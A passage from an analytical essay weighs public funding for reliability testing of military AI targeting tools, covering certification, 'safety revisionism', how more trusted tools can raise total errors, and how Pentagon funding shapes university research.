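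ARI then argues that reliability and speed can support each other. Its example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers, security specialists and operations staff in one team and delivered war-planning software within months. Finding faults early saved the team from repairing them later. If this works for AI, the choice in the triangle is mostly short-term, because a test that delays today's release may prevent a longer interruption next month.

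The example shows that good organisation can make conventional software both fast and secure, but not that the same team could establish a neural network's error rate in desert conditions absent from its training data. ARI also proposes certifying AI before operational use, as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that aviation regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements, never aircraft in general. A certificate for "Claude" or "Maven" would therefore mean little unless it named the version, task and conditions.

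A reliability programme is easy to justify financially, since two full rounds of AI Forge a year, each at the first-round cap, would cost less than 0.1% of what the Pentagon requested for Drone Dominance. The serious drawbacks are delay, the demand on scarce expert time, and the risk that the programme makes people trust weak evidence. Quick checks, and trials run alongside the old system, can reduce the delay. The risk of misplaced trust depends on whether the programme publishes failures as readily as successes.

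### Whether funding would legitimise AI targeting

Some critics object to the programme's aim. If AI should not help choose whom to kill, research that makes it better at doing so could entrench a practice that governments ought to restrict or ban. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots among supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons. Such a ban might not cover decision-support tools, but the moral concern can extend to software that ranks people or buildings for attack.

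Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening its content. For example, engineers traditionally use a safety case to show that a system meets a limit society has already set for a particular use. Some AI companies use the term for arguments that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe or setting a measurable limit. A military buyer could mistake such an argument for proof that the system is safe to use.

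A reliability programme could create the same false impression. AI Forge's challenges cover interpretability, control and robustness, but progress on all three would not determine how many wrong nominations are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to decide that, and cite Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. On this view, companies that advise on the research should not also decide what counts as safe enough.

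This criticism is compatible with public funding and in one respect supports it. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet established engineering standards and comply with the law of war, and checking that it does requires funding. A programme could answer much of their objection if elected officials set the limits and independent evaluators reported whether a tool had met them.

Better tools may encourage more attacks. Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 targets and gets 5% wrong, making 50 errors. A new version gets 1% wrong, so commanders trust it to nominate 10,000 targets, and errors rise to 100. Lawful strikes also increase, along with the civilian harm that the law permits. A reliability programme that measured only the error rate would report a large improvement and miss the increase in errors and civilian harm.

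Refusing to fund tests would not keep these tools out of use, because armed forces already use them. Evidence of poor reliability can also support restrictions, and concern that the LOCAAS munition might attack unintended targets kept it out of service. Simmons-Edler and colleagues support both testing and restrictions. They want AI researchers to help write international testing standards, and they want bans on AI that makes nuclear launch decisions or gives orders to soldiers.

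But this reply addresses only objections based on consequences. Someone who thinks it is wrong for software to rank people as targets will not change their mind if the software becomes more accurate. They could consistently support testing tools already in use, to reduce harm, while opposing any research that would make new uses possible. Most of the funding proposals do not separate this kind of testing from this kind of research.

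### Defence money and academic research

Widder and colleagues examine how military funding affects universities. They collected more than 46,000 US government requests for research proposals and kept 7,187 Pentagon documents issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and group these documents, and chose some to read closely.

They found that calls for "basic" research, which supposedly has no particular application in view, often pointed researchers towards military uses. A 2024 fellowship call asked for ambitious "blue sky" research but required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call, for historically Black colleges and universities, suggested that research on laser sensing could support artillery targeting. Researchers who want the money have a reason to describe their problems in the Pentagon's terms, and the word "basic" makes it easier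 for them to avoid thinking about how the military may use the results.

The calls also follow a pattern that Widder and colleagues call "one small problem". Officials praise a technology's progress, admit that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to close the gap, so the failure of one round of research becomes the reason for the next. The case for AI Forge fits this pattern closely, since DARPA describes rapid commercial progress and then a gap between commercial AI and national security needs.

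Despite this pattern, the gap can be real, as it was for the Air Force program that was right only a quarter of the time. The important question is whether a research programme can conclude that the military should not use a technology, and Widder and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. Calls from 2017 and 2018 described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, and several excluded proposals that used it. By about 2020 the tone had changed, although Widder and colleagues saw no clear public successes in military use that would explain the change.

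They acknowledge that the documents show what officials hoped to fund, not which projects won or what researchers did with the money. They describe their readings as indicative, not as a comprehensive survey. The study therefore shows that funding calls push research in a military direction, but it does not measure how far the research moved.

The pressure may be considerable where a university depends on Pentagon funding. Widder and colleagues report that the Pentagon provides 42% of research funding at Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for AI. Widder's co-author Sireesh Gururaja works there and acknowledges that military funding partly supports him, though not for this study. Researchers may find it hard to refuse such money if it pays for their department's students and equipment.

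AI Forge's preference for open publication reduces the danger of secrecy and could let civilian researchers use the results. But it does not address how topics are chosen, or the moral responsibility that Widder and colleagues say is obscured by the label "basic research". Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest more direct protections. Universities would disclose their military funding, keep civilian and military work apart, and ensure that students join classified projects only if they clearly choose to. Review boards could consider a project's military implications, much as existing boards consider risks to human subjects.

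The U.S. Congress could also send some of the money through civilian agencies, as the Hassan-Banks bill now before it would do with prize competitions. Civilian control would give researchers more freedom to choose their questions but make it harder for them to work with military sensors, secret data and trained targeting staff. Civilian agencies could fund general research on how models fail, while tests of a particular targeting tool would still need close involvement from the armed forces.

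### What the disagreement comes down to

Nobody in this debate defends unreliable tools, and even the January strategy calls for feedback and transparent results. The practical dispute is over the burden of proof. Hegseth's approach requires people who want a delay to justify it, while his critics want the people who field a tool to show first that it works. The burden could reasonably depend on the use, and might fall on those who want to delay a tool that sorts supply requests, but on those who want to field one that ranks buildings for attack.

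Advocates and sceptics also disagree about what causes wrong targets, and each side can cite a famous failure that supports its view. The Pentagon could collect the facts by auditing past strikes. If an audit found that eight in ten wrong targets came from old records, most new money should go to people who maintain and connect databases. If most came from models that misread images or invented details, the case for research would be much stronger.

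Supporters of rapid adoption and critics also disagree about what a programme should be able to do when a tool performs badly in tests. Supporters may welcome research to repair the tool but resist withdrawing it from service. Many critics would support a programme only if it could do either. Funding alone does not settle the disagreement, because Congress could fund excellent tests and still let commanders ignore the results.

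Some disagreement would remain even with perfect evidence. If tests showed that a tool finds ten times as many lawful targets with the same error rate, a commander may value it for that reason, while a critic who accepts the same results may regard the extra destruction as the main reason to oppose it.
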